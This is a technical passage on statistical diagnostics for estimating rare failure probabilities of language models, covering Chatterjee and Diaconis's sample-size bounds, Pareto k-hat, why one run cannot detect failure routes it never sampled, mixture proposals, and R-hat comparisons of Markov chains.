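In the two-route example, the divergence L is 10.1, so Chatterjee and Diaconis's threshold of e^L draws is about 24,500. Their theorem also limits what a shorter run can achieve.

Let ρ = w/μ for a failure drawn from the original distribution. If N = e^(L−t), then for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(μ̂ ≥ (1 − δ)μ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P(ln ρ ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ).

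For N = 1,000, t is 3.2. With δ = 0.5, the first term is 0.20 and the second is 0.1/0.5 = 0.20. The estimate therefore has at least a 60% chance of falling below half the true value, and the actual chance is 99%.

A matching bound covers longer runs. With N = e^(L+t), the average relative error is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√P(ln ρ > L + t/2).

In the example, this bound requires about 240 million draws to guarantee a 10% error, whereas 8.1 million are enough for a 10% standard error. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to get optimal bounds. The quantity e^L is also only a rough guide here because ln ρ varies widely, from −1.6 on route A to 11.4 on route B.

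Calculating L exactly would require knowing where the failures lie, so it has to be estimated from the run. In the typical run, each failure has weight 2×10⁻⁶ and the estimated μ is 10⁻⁶, so every estimated ρ is 2. This gives an estimated L of ln 2 and an estimated required sample size of two draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis expect estimates of the divergence to share the weaknesses of variance estimates, because both are importance-sampling estimates.

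Chatterjee and Diaconis base their criticism of the variance check partly on a proof. They show that for any tolerance ε there is a sample size, depending only on ε, by which the estimated variance falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This holds for any pair of distributions and any function within a fixed size limit. True convergence can take arbitrarily many draws, so a test that passes by a fixed sample size can't be tracking it. That sample size is impractically large, about 10³⁰³ draws for ε = 0.1, and the theorem concerns absolute variance. They suspect that normalised versions have the same problem but do not prove it.

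They also give a practical example in which the proposal is the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses, the target is the number in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the quantity to estimate is the target's total probability, which is 1. Over runs of up to a million draws, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small and understated the actual error. The true variance overstates the required sample size, putting it at about 1.16¹⁰⁰, or 2.8 million, while e^L is about 3,700.

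As an alternative, Chatterjee and Diaconis propose the largest weight's share of the total,

Q = max w(xᵢ) / Σ w(xᵢ),

averaged over repeated samples of the same size. They suggest accepting the sample size when the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. If the logarithms of the weights concentrate and the sample is too small, the largest weight is comparable to the sum of all the others. They prove that a small average is necessary for convergence. Their case that it is also sufficient is a heuristic argument, which they make rigorous for some models from statistical physics. In a test on random self-avoiding paths across a 10 × 10 grid, the average exceeded 0.2 at 1,000 draws and became small at around 10,000.

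The typical run passes the check because its largest weight is 2 out of a total of 1,000, a share of 0.002. Applied to the failures alone, the check measures the share of the estimate that comes from one draw, which is also 0.002 (1/500). Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge a counterexample with the same structure, in which one point among a very large number has about half of the target's probability and the proposal gives every point equal probability.

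Averaging over repeated runs helps with the failures-only version. Among 500 runs, about five would contain a draw from B, which would account for nearly all of that run's estimate. The average share would be about 0.012, just above the threshold. But 500 runs contain 500,000 draws, and pooling them would reveal B without any diagnostic.

### Error that stops falling as the sample grows

Choi and Glynn analyse what an estimator returns before it converges. They take an event that becomes exponentially rarer as a parameter n grows, and let the sample size grow as e^(rn). The estimate then approaches the probability of only those failures that a sample of this size can reach. A larger r brings more failures within reach, so the estimate starts too low and rises as r increases. The sample size at which it becomes correct agrees with Chatterjee and Diaconis's e^L, and Choi reached the result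 independently in a 2014 dissertation.

The analysis also explains why the sample variance can be misleadingly small. The failures that contribute most to the mean can differ from those that contribute most to the average squared weight, and a sample large enough to include the former may still be too small to include any of the latter.

To describe accuracy at a given sample size, they define the logarithmic relative accuracy (LRA) as the limit, as n grows, of

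−(1/n) ln |μ̂/μ − 1|.

An LRA of δ means that the relative error shrinks like e^(−δn). In one worked example, the event is that the average of n standard normal variables is either above 1 or below −1.2, and the proposal is centred on 1. With e^(rn) draws, the formula gives an LRA of r/2 up to r = 0.44, then 0.22 until r = 2.42, after which it rises again. For n = 10, ignoring constant factors, the error falls until about 80 draws, stays near 10% until about 3×10¹⁰ draws, and then falls again. For most of the interval where the error stays near 10%, a run samples only the upper region, and its reported standard error keeps shrinking.

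An error of 10% is often acceptable, and Choi and Glynn argue that rare-event work seldom needs high accuracy. The error stalls at a low level here because the run misses the less probable region. In the two-route example, the missed route holds 90% of the failure probability, so a typical run's error stalls at 90%.

The LRA, which Choi and Glynn present as a diagnostic, cannot be computed from a run's samples because its definition contains the true probability. It is useful for comparing proposals on problems simple enough to analyse in advance. Choi and Glynn show, for instance, that a mixture of proposals has the LRA of its best component at each sample size.

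### Pareto k-hat

The checks so far summarise the weights that a run has produced. Pareto k-hat uses the largest of them to judge how much larger the weights might get. Vehtari and colleagues fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which the largest weights exceed a cut-off:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ky/σ)^(−1/k).

Here σ sets the scale and k determines how heavy the tail is. When k is positive, the mean is finite only if k < 1, and the variance only if k < 1/2.

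From S weights, the fit uses the largest M = min(S/5, 3√S), or about 95 out of 1,000. A small correction pulls the result towards 0.5, as though ten further observations had that value. Vehtari and colleagues interpret the estimate, k-hat, as follows:

| k-hat | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Importance sampling is very stable |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | The variance is finite, but errors grow as k nears 1/2 |
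| 1/2 to 0.7 | The variance is infinite, but smoothed estimates remain usable |
| 0.7 to 1 | Convergence is impractically slow and error estimates are unreliable |
| 1 or more | Even the mean of the fitted tail is infinite |

The smoothing in the third row replaces the M largest weights with the values the fitted distribution predicts for them, capped at the largest observed weight. This reduces jumps but adds some bias. Because of the cap, it can't correct for a failure route whose weights are far larger than any in the sample.

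The 2024 version of the method lowers the warning threshold for small samples. The threshold is now the smaller of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀S, where S is the number of weights. It is 0.63 for 500 weights, 0.67 for 1,000, and 0.7 from about 2,200 onward.

A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many outputs, so if the support condition holds, the weights have a maximum and their variance is finite. *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (Paananen, Piironen and colleagues, 2020) points out that estimators with finite variance can still behave at practical sample sizes just like those with infinite variance. In such cases k-hat is still useful because it describes the behaviour an analyst will see in runs of feasible length.

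k-hat also depends on which weights are fitted. Paananen and colleagues distinguish the common weights w(x) from the expectation-specific weights, here w(x)f(x). The plain importance-sampling estimate is an average of the expectation-specific weights, while the self-normalised estimate used with Markov chains depends on both. For functions that can equal zero, Vehtari and colleagues suggest fitting √(1 + f(x)²) · w(x). With a rare failure, this keeps every harmless case in the data. In the typical run, the 95 largest values would all be harmless cases, so k-hat would describe a tail with no failures in it. Fitting only the failures' weights avoids this.

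Even then, the typical run passes, because its 500 failures have identical weights and there is no tail to fit. If the weights in route A were spread evenly between 10⁻⁶ and 3×10⁻⁶, the true k would be −1 and k-hat would be about −0.8, far below every threshold.

Paananen and colleagues also use k-hat to guide an adaptive method. They accept a change to the proposal only if it lowers k-hat, and stop once k-hat drops below 0.7. In a search for failures, this rule could favour a proposal that stops sampling one route to failure, because k-hat can fall when that route's large weights disappear from the sample.

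Paananen and colleagues also report that k-hat accurately identified convergence problems across their experiments, for direct sampling as well as importance sampling. In one experiment, they fitted a normal distribution to 29 ordinary data points and tested how well it predicted a 30th, an outlier that they moved progressively further away. The exact answer was available for comparison. As the outlier moved, the answer depended increasingly on parameter values far out in the tail, and the estimates became biased even when the draws came directly from the correct distribution.

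### A heavy tail that shows in the weights

A variant of the two-route example shows when these checks succeed. Suppose the failures form a continuum from garbled prompts to ordinary-looking ones, and let x measure how ordinary a failing prompt looks, starting from 0. Among failures drawn from p, x follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The search favours garbled text, so under q the mean is 0.1. As before, failures have probability 10⁻⁵ under p, and they now have probability 0.5 under q. The weight of a failure is

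w(x) = 10⁻⁵e^(−x) / (0.5 × 10e^(−10x)) = 2×10⁻⁶ · e^(9x).

The most garbled failures have the same weight as route A, and the weight increases steadily as failures become less garbled. Half of the failures under p have x above 0.69, compared with about one in 1,000 under q. q therefore covers the failures under p very poorly, but some draws fall partway along the range of x and have visibly larger weights. The weights follow a generalised Pareto distribution with k = 0.9.

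The last column below describes a representative run of 1,000 draws, with 500 failures at evenly spaced quantiles of their distribution:

| Check | Typical two-route run | Two routes, from known probabilities | Continuum run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 5.6×10⁻⁶ (true value 10⁻⁵) |
| Relative standard error | 3% | 900% | 20% |
| Average of all weights | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
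| Full-batch ESS ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ESS ratio among failures | 1.0 | 0.000025 | 0.05 |
| Largest weight's share of the estimate | 0.2% | – | 18% |
| k-hat of the failures' weights | No tail to fit | – | About 0.85 |

The continuum run's estimate is 44% too low, and its standard error is still too small, since the 95% interval ends at 7.9×10⁻⁶, below the true value. The two checks on all the weights again show no problem. But the 500 failures have an effective sample size of only about 23, a single draw supplies 18% of the estimate, and k-hat is well above 0.7. An analyst who looked at any of these three diagnostics would know not to trust the estimate.

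The value of k also helps determine whether to improve the proposal or lengthen the run. At k = 0.9, the proposal needs improving, because a run ten times as long would still fall about 35% short. Solving the 2024 threshold for S gives 10^(1/(1−k)), or about 10¹⁰ draws, while naive sampling needs only 10⁷ for 10% accuracy.

Because k-hat is itself an estimate, it can fail to flag an unreliable run. With 500 failures, the fit uses only 67 weights, so k-hat has a standard error of roughly 0.2. K-hat would therefore fall below 0.7 in about one such run in four, and below the 2024 threshold of 0.63 in about one in seven.

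## Why one run cannot detect failures it never sampled

A typical run of the two-route example passes every check on its own samples, yet misses the failures on route B. A more sophisticated statistic computed from those samples would not detect them either, because if route B had been harmless, the run would have produced exactly the same samples and its estimate would have been right.

### Two worlds with the same samples

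Suppose two scenarios share the same model, original distribution p and proposal q, but differ in what counts as a failure. In the two-route scenario, A and B both count as failures and μ = 10⁻⁵. In the A-only scenario, the judge labels every case from B harmless and μ = 10⁻⁶. A run of 1,000 draws that contains nothing from B gives an estimate of about 10⁻⁶ in both scenarios, which is correct in the A-only scenario but ten times too low in the two-route scenario.

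Let a diagnostic be any rule that takes the N sampled cases, their weights and the judge's verdicts, and either raises an alarm or stays silent. It can be as elaborate as the analyst likes. Its power is limited for the following reasons:

1. The draws come from q, which is the same in both worlds, so a single set of draws can stand for a run in either.
2. The weights p(x)/q(x) are the same too. Only the verdicts f(x) can differ, and only on cases from B.
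3. If no draw falls in B, the rule receives identical input in both worlds and gives the same answer.
4. The probability of an alarm can therefore differ between the worlds by no more than the probability that some draw falls in B, which is 1 − (1 − q(B))^N, or at most N·q(B).

In symbols,

P(alarm in the two-route world) ≤ P(alarm in the A-only world) + N·q(B).

The left-hand side is the probability that the diagnostic detects the error, and the first term on the right is its false-alarm rate. In the example, N·q(B) = 1,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 1%, so a diagnostic with a 5% false-alarm rate will detect the tenfold error at most 6% of the time. A diagnostic that ignored the samples and raised an alarm at random in 5% of runs would detect it 5% of the time.

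The same limit applies to confidence intervals. If a method's intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time in both the A-only and two-route worlds, then in the A-only world they must contain 10⁻⁶ in at least 95% of runs and 10⁻⁵ in at least 94%. At least 89% of those runs must therefore give an interval that contains both rates and so spans a factor of ten. The usual interval from this run is much narrower, from 0.94×10⁻⁶ to 1.06×10⁻⁶. In the two-route world, the usual interval contains the true rate only when a draw from B widens it, which happens about 1% of the time.

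To detect the error 95% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate, a run needs at least a 90% chance of drawing from B. That takes about 230,000 draws from this proposal and about 256,000 from p, so the search makes B only slightly easier to find.

The argument also holds if the analyst tunes the proposal during the run, provided judged samples are the tuning's only source of information about failures. Until the judge evaluates a case from B, the search takes the same steps in both worlds. The limit is then the probability that the judge evaluates at least one such case, during tuning or afterwards. The argument fails only if the analyst has other information that rules out one of the worlds.

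### Repeating the run

Ten runs with the same proposal make 10,000 draws, and the chance that at least one falls in B is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^10,000, or about 9.5%. In the other 90.5% of cases, all ten estimates lie within several percent of 10⁻⁶ and their average has a standard error of about 1%. Ten runs from one proposal contain the same information as a single run ten times as long, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. It would take about 70 such runs to have a 50% chance of at least one draw in B. Repeating the search as well can help more, because a new search may end at a proposal that gives B a much higher probability.

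### When a missed region matters

In rare-event theory, a dominating point is, roughly, the most probable failure in one part of the failure region. The standard advice is to find all of these points and build a proposal with one component aimed at each. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that this is often unnecessary. Missing a region inflates the variance because samples from it have enormous weights, but a run of moderate length almost never draws such a sample. They therefore propose judging an estimator by whether its estimate is close to the truth with high probability at a moderate sample size, rather than by its variance.

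For a broad class of problems with finitely many dominating points, aiming at the most probable one is provably enough as the event becomes rarer, provided no other point is equally probable. The other regions' share of the failure probability shrinks to zero, and so does the relative error from missing them.

At any particular level of rarity, though, the missed share can be large. Bai and colleagues give an example equivalent to a standard normal variable for which values above 4 or below −4.04 count as failures. In line with their theorem, the proposal is a normal distribution centred on 4, the most probable failure. The lower region has 84% as much probability as the upper one, but a draw from the proposal lands there with probability 4.4×10⁻¹⁶. A run of 1,000 draws will almost certainly miss the lower region and give an estimate about 46% too low.

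They consider an error of this size arguably acceptable, since the order of magnitude is right. But they note that their guarantee holds only for moderate sample sizes, so an analyst can't rely on longer runs to correct the error, and they call for diagnostics that detect underestimation. No diagnostic based on the run's samples alone could detect it here, because with N = 1,000 the missed region adds at most 4.4×10⁻¹³ to the probability of an alarm.

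In one simulation, a ten-step random walk fails if it strays too far in either direction. Failure is equally likely in each direction, but the proposal is aimed at only one. In the rarest case reported for this problem, 10,000 draws gave an estimate of 9.4×10⁻⁸ with a 95% margin of error of 0.6×10⁻⁸. A run of ten million draws aimed at both directions estimated the probability at 1.9×10⁻⁷, about twice as high. The chance that a 10,000-draw run contains any failure in the other direction is about 0.6%, so a diagnostic with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect this error at most 5.6% of the time.

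Their reassuring results depend on finding the most probable failures. An adversarial search looks for failures that are easy to reach, which may not be the most probable ones. In the two-route example, it finds the route with 10% of the failure probability and misses the one with 90%.

### Why worse coverage can look better

Yang and colleagues point out that a finite batch understates the chi-square divergence χ², their measure of uneven coverage, most severely where coverage is worst. The two-route example shows the pattern if A keeps its probability of 0.5 under the proposal while B's varies:

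| Probability of B under the proposal | True χ² | Chance that 1,000 draws miss B and give an estimated χ² of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.9 | Negligible |
| 10⁻³ | 405 | 37% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 40,500 | 99% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 4.05 million | 99.99% |

Moderate under-coverage of B is detectable because B still appears in the sample with visibly larger weights than A, but severe under-coverage removes B from the sample and leaves weights that look perfectly even. Yang and colleagues therefore warn that a high observed effective sample size does not guarantee good coverage, since unobserved routes can make the true χ² arbitrarily large without lowering the observed effective sample size.

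A high effective sample size can also mislead the search while it is still running. Their method relaxes its penalty on departing from the original model whenever the observed effective sample size exceeds a target. A batch that has lost a failure route may well exceed that target, so the penalty can weaken when it should strengthen. They also note that favouring the failures already found can lower the probability of the others, making them harder to discover later. They use effective sample size only as rough feedback during training.

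### Mixing in whole samples from the original distribution

The most direct safeguard is to make sure that the proposal can't neglect any region too badly. For each sample, the analyst draws from p with probability α and from the search's own proposal, s, otherwise. The combined proposal is

q(x) = αp(x) + (1 − α)s(x).

Since q(x) is always at least αp(x), no importance weight exceeds 1/α. The variance of the estimate is then at most μ/(αN), so the mixture is never much worse than naive sampling with αN draws. The lower bound on q also guarantees the support condition.

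The mixture also makes the absence of a failure informative. A region with probability m under p has probability at least αm under q, so the zero-failure bound for naive sampling applies with αN draws in place of N. If no draw falls in the region, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that

m ≤ 3/(αN).

Statisticians call the naive version, 3/N, the "rule of three". The analyst has to fix the region before drawing the samples, for instance as "every failure outside route A". That definition covers all the unknown routes together, but it requires a reliable way to tell whether a new failure belongs to A.

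A mixture needs more samples than naive sampling to reach the same bound, because the bound depends only on the draws from p and a mixture has fewer of them. With α = 0.1, limiting the unseen failure probability to 10⁻⁵ takes 3 million samples without a failure outside A, whereas naive sampling needs only 300,000. Raising α to 0.5 reduces the requirement to 600,000, and it reaches 300,000 only at α = 1, which is naive sampling. For a bound of 10⁻⁹ with α = 0.1, the requirement is 30 billion.

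In the two-route example, mixing also does not make B easier to find. The search's proposal already gives B a probability of 10⁻⁵, slightly more than the 9×10⁻⁶ it has under p, so mixing with α = 0.1 lowers it to 9.9×10⁻⁶. A run of 1,000 draws still misses B 99% of the time. Mixing makes a much bigger difference when the proposal gives a region far less probability than p does. In the example with failures above 4 or below −4.04, mixing raises the chance of drawing from the lower region from 4.4×10⁻¹⁶ to about 2.7×10⁻⁶, and a run of about 1.1 million draws would sample that region at least once 95% of the time.

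### Mixing one token at a time

Angell and colleagues mix the original model into their proposal at every token instead of once per output. At each step, the next token's probability is α times its probability under the original model plus 1 − α times its probability under the altered, less safe model. They explain that any α above zero keeps the divergence from the original model to the proposal finite.

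A finite divergence can still be enormous. Each token has at least α times its original probability, so an output y of T tokens satisfies only

q(y) ≥ α^T · p(y).

In effect, the method chooses a model at random for each token, and the guaranteed factor is the probability that it chooses the original model for all T tokens. With α = 0.5 and T = 100, this factor is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, so an importance weight could be as large as 10³⁰. Choosing once per output would guarantee a factor of 0.5, whatever the length.

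The factor of α^T is a worst case. With α = 0.5, if the altered model underweights an output at only five positions and matches the original at the rest, the output keeps at least 0.5⁵, or 1/32, of its original probability. But an analyst can't count the underweighted positions in an output that nobody has seen. Switching to the original model partway through the output gives a stronger guarantee, because only the tokens before the switch contribute factors of α. If the switch comes after ten tokens, with the same α, the factor is 1/1,024, and reaching the rule-of-three bound of 10⁻⁵ takes about 300 million samples.

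Angell and colleagues choose α and the switch point to fit the failures in their trial outputs, so nothing keeps α high to protect against failures that the trials missed.

The analyst can easily choose between the two language models once per output. They generate the whole output from the chosen model, compute the output's probability under both, and combine the two probabilities in the formula for q. This adds one evaluation per output, but the rule-of-three bound still needs more samples than naive sampling does.

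### Ruling out unseen routes by assumption

The two-worlds argument assumes that judged samples are the only source of information about which cases fail. Knowledge of the model's structure could rule out the two-route world, which would justify saying nothing about B. Several kinds of structure would rule it out, but each is a demanding condition.

Smoothness means that similar cases have similar scores. If failure occurs when a score reaches 0, and the score changes by at most c per unit of distance, then a tested case with a score of −1 rules out every failure within a distance of 1/c. The analyst needs a meaningful distance, a proven value of c and enough tests to cover the whole space. Text does not suit this method well. Yang and colleagues note that GPT-2 Small, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, can produce about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token outputs. Even if each test also ruled out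 failure in every output that differs from the tested one by a single token, covering the space would take at least 10⁴¹ tests. Similar wording also does not guarantee similar risk, as Angell and colleagues showed by testing rewordings.

A failure region is convex if every point on the straight line between two failures is also a failure. When the inputs are normally distributed, a convex region has a single dominating point, and the entire region lies beyond a flat boundary through that point. Once the point is found, the probability of everything beyond the boundary is an upper bound on μ. The example with failures above 4 and below −4.04 isn't convex, because 0 lies between them and is safe. Convexity isn't defined for prompts, because there is no straight line from one string of tokens to another.

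A convex failure region doesn't rule out a second route to failure when the distribution of activations is unknown. Parulekar and Liu's splitting method works on the activations just before the model scores possible next tokens. If those scores are linear in the activations, the region where a chosen token scores highest is convex. But the activations don't follow a normal distribution, and an unfamiliar kind of input could produce a separate cluster of them inside that region.

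A verified bound comes from a mathematical proof that no case in some region fails. If the proof covers every case outside route A except a set with probability v under the original distribution p, the unseen failure probability is at most v. A bound of 10⁻⁵ therefore requires v to be no more than 10⁻⁵. The proof also needs a precise definition of failure. If a second language model judges the answers, the proof must cover both the model that writes them and the judge. Proofs on that scale are not available for the language models discussed here.

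A complete list of dominating points would also rule out unseen routes to failure. Bai and colleagues use an algorithm that finds the most probable failure, removes everything beyond the flat boundary through it, and searches the remaining region for the next most probable failure. The list is complete when no failures remain. They tried this on a handwritten-digit classification network with two layers of 20 neurons each, where a failure is a misclassification caused by random noise in the image. The algorithm took a week to find the first 100 points, and they stopped it before it had finished.

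An incomplete list of failure points doesn't bound the total probability of the failures it misses. The algorithm finds points in decreasing order of probability, so each missing point can add at most the probability of everything beyond the flat boundary through the last point found. But the number of missing points is unknown, and a later point can add more than an earlier one. At one noise level, the eighth point added about twice as much as the third. For this network, estimates based on 1, 20 and 40 points were almost the same and agreed with naive sampling where it was feasible, so the omission was mostly harmless. The uncertainty estimates were less reliable. At the highest noise level in the coverage test, nominal 95% intervals contained the reference value 88% of the time with one point and 95% of the time with 100. Checking this took 10 billion naive samples, which is practical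 only because the network is so small.

The list is even harder to obtain for language models. The algorithm relies on continuous inputs with a known distribution, and its solver uses the fact that the digit network is piecewise linear. Text is discrete, and the attention layers in a standard language model are not piecewise linear.

If a failure is simply the appearance of a particular token, the model's next-token probabilities give the chance of that token at every step, even in outputs where it never appeared. Yang and colleagues use these probabilities to calculate reference values for their test events. There is no comparable formula when failure depends on a judge's verdict on a complete answer.

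## Comparing Markov chains started from widely spread points

A Markov chain that never leaves route A gives no sign that route B exists. A second chain started in B would quickly expose the problem, because the two chains would settle on different values. Comparing chains can therefore reveal an error that a single run would not show, provided that at least one chain starts in a route that the others miss.

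### Several chains or one long chain

In 1992 Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin proposed running several chains from widely spread (overdispersed) starting points. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Roy, 2019) describes their reasoning. Before convergence, each chain has explored only part of the target distribution, so the variance within a chain is too small. The variance across all the chains is too large because they still reflect their starting points. As the chains run, both estimates approach the true variance, and the analyst stops when they nearly match.

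Their procedure discards the first half of every chain, which Roy considers wasteful. Flegal, Haran and Jones (2008), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, add that the procedure applies no more widely than an ordinary standard error, because both rely on a central limit theorem for Markov chains.

Charles Geyer argued for one long chain instead. Roy also recommends single long runs for the final estimate, partly because a longer run may reach new parts of the target. Suppose a chain in A takes 100,000 steps on average to cross to B, and a chain in B takes 900,000 to return. A fully mixed chain then spends 90% of its time in B. Ten chains of 100,000 steps, all starting in A, spend about 36% of their time in B on average, while one chain of a million steps that also starts in A spends about 82%, because the starting point affects a smaller share of its steps.

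But if the crossing takes a billion steps, both designs will almost certainly stay in A, and the long chain will look stable. Only a chain that starts in B can then show that something is wrong.

### How R-hat compares the chains

R-hat turns Gelman and Rubin's comparison into one number. Suppose M chains each record N values of some quantity, such as a score. Let W be the average variance within a chain, and let D be the variance of the M chain means, calculated with M − 1 in the denominator. Then

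R-hat = √[ ((N − 1)/N · W + D) / W ] ≈ √(1 + D/W).

If four chains of 1,000 draws have means of 0, 0, 5 and 5, and each has a variance of 1, the overall mean is 2.5, so D = 4 × 2.5²/3 = 8.33 and R-hat = √(0.999 + 8.33), or about 3.05. If all four chains are stuck on the same route, their means are nearly equal, D is close to zero and R-hat is 1.00, the same value that four fully mixed chains would give.

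Even converged chains differ slightly because each has a limited number of draws. If the chains have a combined effective sample size of ESS, the variance of a chain mean is about W·M/ESS, so R-hat is about √(1 + M/ESS). For four chains, the traditional cutoff of 1.1 corresponds to only about 19 effective draws, and a cutoff of 1.01 to about 200. Vats and Knudson (2018), in *Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic*, use a similar relationship to choose the cutoff from the precision an analyst needs. They also show a run with an R-hat of 1.0053 whose estimated density was still far from the true density.

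Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend running at least four chains and requiring an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400. They found that R-hat can fall below 1.1 well before convergence. This can happen when the early steps pull every chain towards the centre of the distribution and the chains later spread out again.

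### Variants of R-hat

The basic R-hat formula compares only chain means, so it misses differences that leave the means equal. Suppose every chain spends its first half near 0 and its second half near 5. Each chain has a mean of 2.5, so R-hat is 1.00 even though none has settled. Split R-hat treats each half as a separate chain and gives about 2.85 for four original chains with a variance of 1 within each half.

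Heavy tails can hide a difference between chains, because a few extreme values can inflate W. Vehtari and colleagues simulated four chains from a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance, and shifted one chain by two units. Over 1,000 repetitions, split R-hat stayed well below 1.1. Rank-normalised R-hat replaces each value with its rank among the draws from all the chains, converts the ranks to a normal scale and then applies the split formula. It is better for monitoring importance weights, which often have heavy tails.

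Chains can also have the same mean but different spreads. In another simulation, Vehtari and colleagues gave one of four chains a third of the variance of the others, as if it had failed to explore the tails, and split R-hat again missed the problem. Folded R-hat first replaces each value with its distance from the overall median, so a chain that stays near the centre has a lower average than the rest. Vehtari and colleagues recommend using the larger of the rank-normalised and folded R-hats.

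*On the use of a local R-hat to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2023) constructs chains that pass both checks. One chain follows a uniform distribution, one a normal and one a Laplace, all with the same centre and the same average distance σ from it. The chance of landing more than 3σ above the centre is zero for the uniform, 0.8% for the normal and 2.5% for the Laplace. If failure meant crossing that threshold, the three chains would give very different failure rates.

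Local R-hat converts each value to 1 if it is at or below a threshold x and to 0 otherwise, then compares the proportion of 1s across chains. The chains disagree most at the threshold that gives the largest result.

Moins and colleagues also show that a suitable cutoff depends on the number of chains. With an effective sample size of 400 and a 5% false-alarm rate, the cutoff for local R-hat at one threshold is 1.010 for four chains and 1.144 for 100 chains. The same calculation gives about 1.055 for the 32 chains that Wu and Hilton ran.

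### What to monitor for a rare failure

R-hat is undefined for the failure indicator f(x), the obvious quantity to monitor, if no chain finds a failure or if every recorded sample is a failure. In both cases W and D are zero, which makes R-hat 0/0.

R-hat is hardly more informative when the indicator changes only occasionally. Suppose an event makes up 0.1% of the samples in two chains and 1% in the other two. The rates differ tenfold, but R-hat is only about 1.002. Moins and colleagues prove that local R-hat always tends to 1 in the far tails, and they provide a chi-square test that accounts for the effective sample size. With 10,000 effective draws, the test statistic for this example is about 37, compared with a 5% critical value of 7.8, so the test detects a disagreement that the fixed R-hat cutoff misses.

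Tilting the distribution towards failures makes the indicator more informative. In the tilted version of the two-route example, a well-mixed chain spends 5% of its time in A and 45% in B, while a chain that never reaches B spends about 9% in A. The table gives long-run R-hat values for four chains:

| Quantity monitored | Two chains mix fully, two miss B | All four miss B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the sample is a failure | 1.16 | 1.00 |
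| Whether it belongs to route A | 1.004 | 1.00 |
| Whether it belongs to route B | 1.24 | 0/0 |

An analyst who monitors only route A would miss the disagreement, even when two chains have found B. The analyst should monitor membership of every known route, along with the score that guides the chain and the upper quantiles of that score. The score changes before a chain finds any failure, so it can show that the chain is drifting or stuck among harmless cases. But two routes can have similar scores, and then only route membership distinguishes them.

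A membership indicator can't be defined for an unknown route. R*, a method by Lambert and Vehtari that Moins and colleagues describe, is a partial remedy. It trains a classifier to predict which chain each sample came from, and the classifier should do no better than chance if the chains have converged to the same distribution. Applied to prompts, R* could separate garbled text from ordinary requests before anyone had identified the two routes, as long as different chains had visited them.

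### Rare completions from a small language model

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use R-hat to decide which samples enter an estimate. They study TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on simple children's stories, and estimate how often it produces text that is very hard to read. Every completion is 100 tokens long and continues the same opening sentence. They score completions with the automated readability index, which rises with word and sentence length, and cap the score at 15, just above the level for university students. In a parallel analysis, they score completions by log-probability.

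Like Wu and Hilton's chains, theirs sample from tilted versions of p,

p_λ(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(−λφ(x)),

where φ(x) is the score and the bias λ controls the direction and strength of the tilt. At each step, a chain cuts the current completion at a random position and the original model writes a new ending. The chain accepts the new completion x′ with probability

min(1, exp(−λ(φ(x′) − φ(x)))).

The model's probabilities cancel from this rule because the same model generates the new ending. The technique, called transition path sampling, comes from the study of dynamical systems in physics and chemistry.

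Dorman and colleagues use ten biases of increasing strength in each direction and run each chain for 40,000 steps at each bias. A chain starts from an ordinary completion, and at each new bias it continues from its latest completion, so it begins close to the new target. They collect 400,000 samples per bias in total, which implies ten parallel chains. They discard the first 10% of each chain as burn-in, then remove all samples from any bias with an R-hat of 1.1 or more.

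Their formula omits the square root, so their cutoff corresponds to √1.1, or about 1.05, on the usual scale. That is stricter than the traditional 1.1 but looser than 1.01. For ten converged chains, this cutoff corresponds to about 100 effective draws out of the 360,000 that remain at each bias after burn-in.

Dorman and colleagues recover probabilities under p by combining the surviving samples with 200,000 ordinary completions. They use the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, which treats the combined set as draws from a mixture of all the tilted distributions and solves for their unknown normalising constants together. This works only if neighbouring distributions overlap. They measure the overlap as the chance that a sample found under one bias came from the other, and use 0.03 as the minimum.

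Using roughly as many generated tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, the method estimated densities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could reach. The least readable completions often repeated one syllable dozens of times. Direct sampling can't confirm the lowest estimates, although Yang and colleagues have tested the sampler on events of known probability.

### Error bars from resampled and shortened chains

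Dorman and colleagues calculate confidence intervals with a bootstrap over chains. They draw whole chains with replacement, then repeat the burn-in, the R-hat filter and the final calculation. They do this 100 times to obtain a 96% interval. Resampling whole chains preserves the correlation between steps. But if all ten chains miss a failure route, every resampled set misses it too, so the interval doesn't widen to account for it.

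They also repeat the estimate using only the first half of the steps at each bias. The difference was usually small relative to the full estimate, but in parts of the tails it was nearly as large as the estimate. They conclude that the tail estimates may still change substantially but probably have the right order of magnitude. A difference that large would support their conclusion if the estimate roughly halved when the remaining steps were included. But the shorter chains may instead have had almost no samples in that range, in which case the estimate might keep growing with more steps.

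The estimates from half and full chains differed by about half the width of the confidence interval or slightly less. Dorman and colleagues therefore suggest running longer chains before adding more, because extra steps reduce both bias and variance while extra chains reduce only variance. This supports Geyer's preference for long runs when the chains are still drifting. The advice doesn't help with a route so isolated that chains twice as long still miss it.

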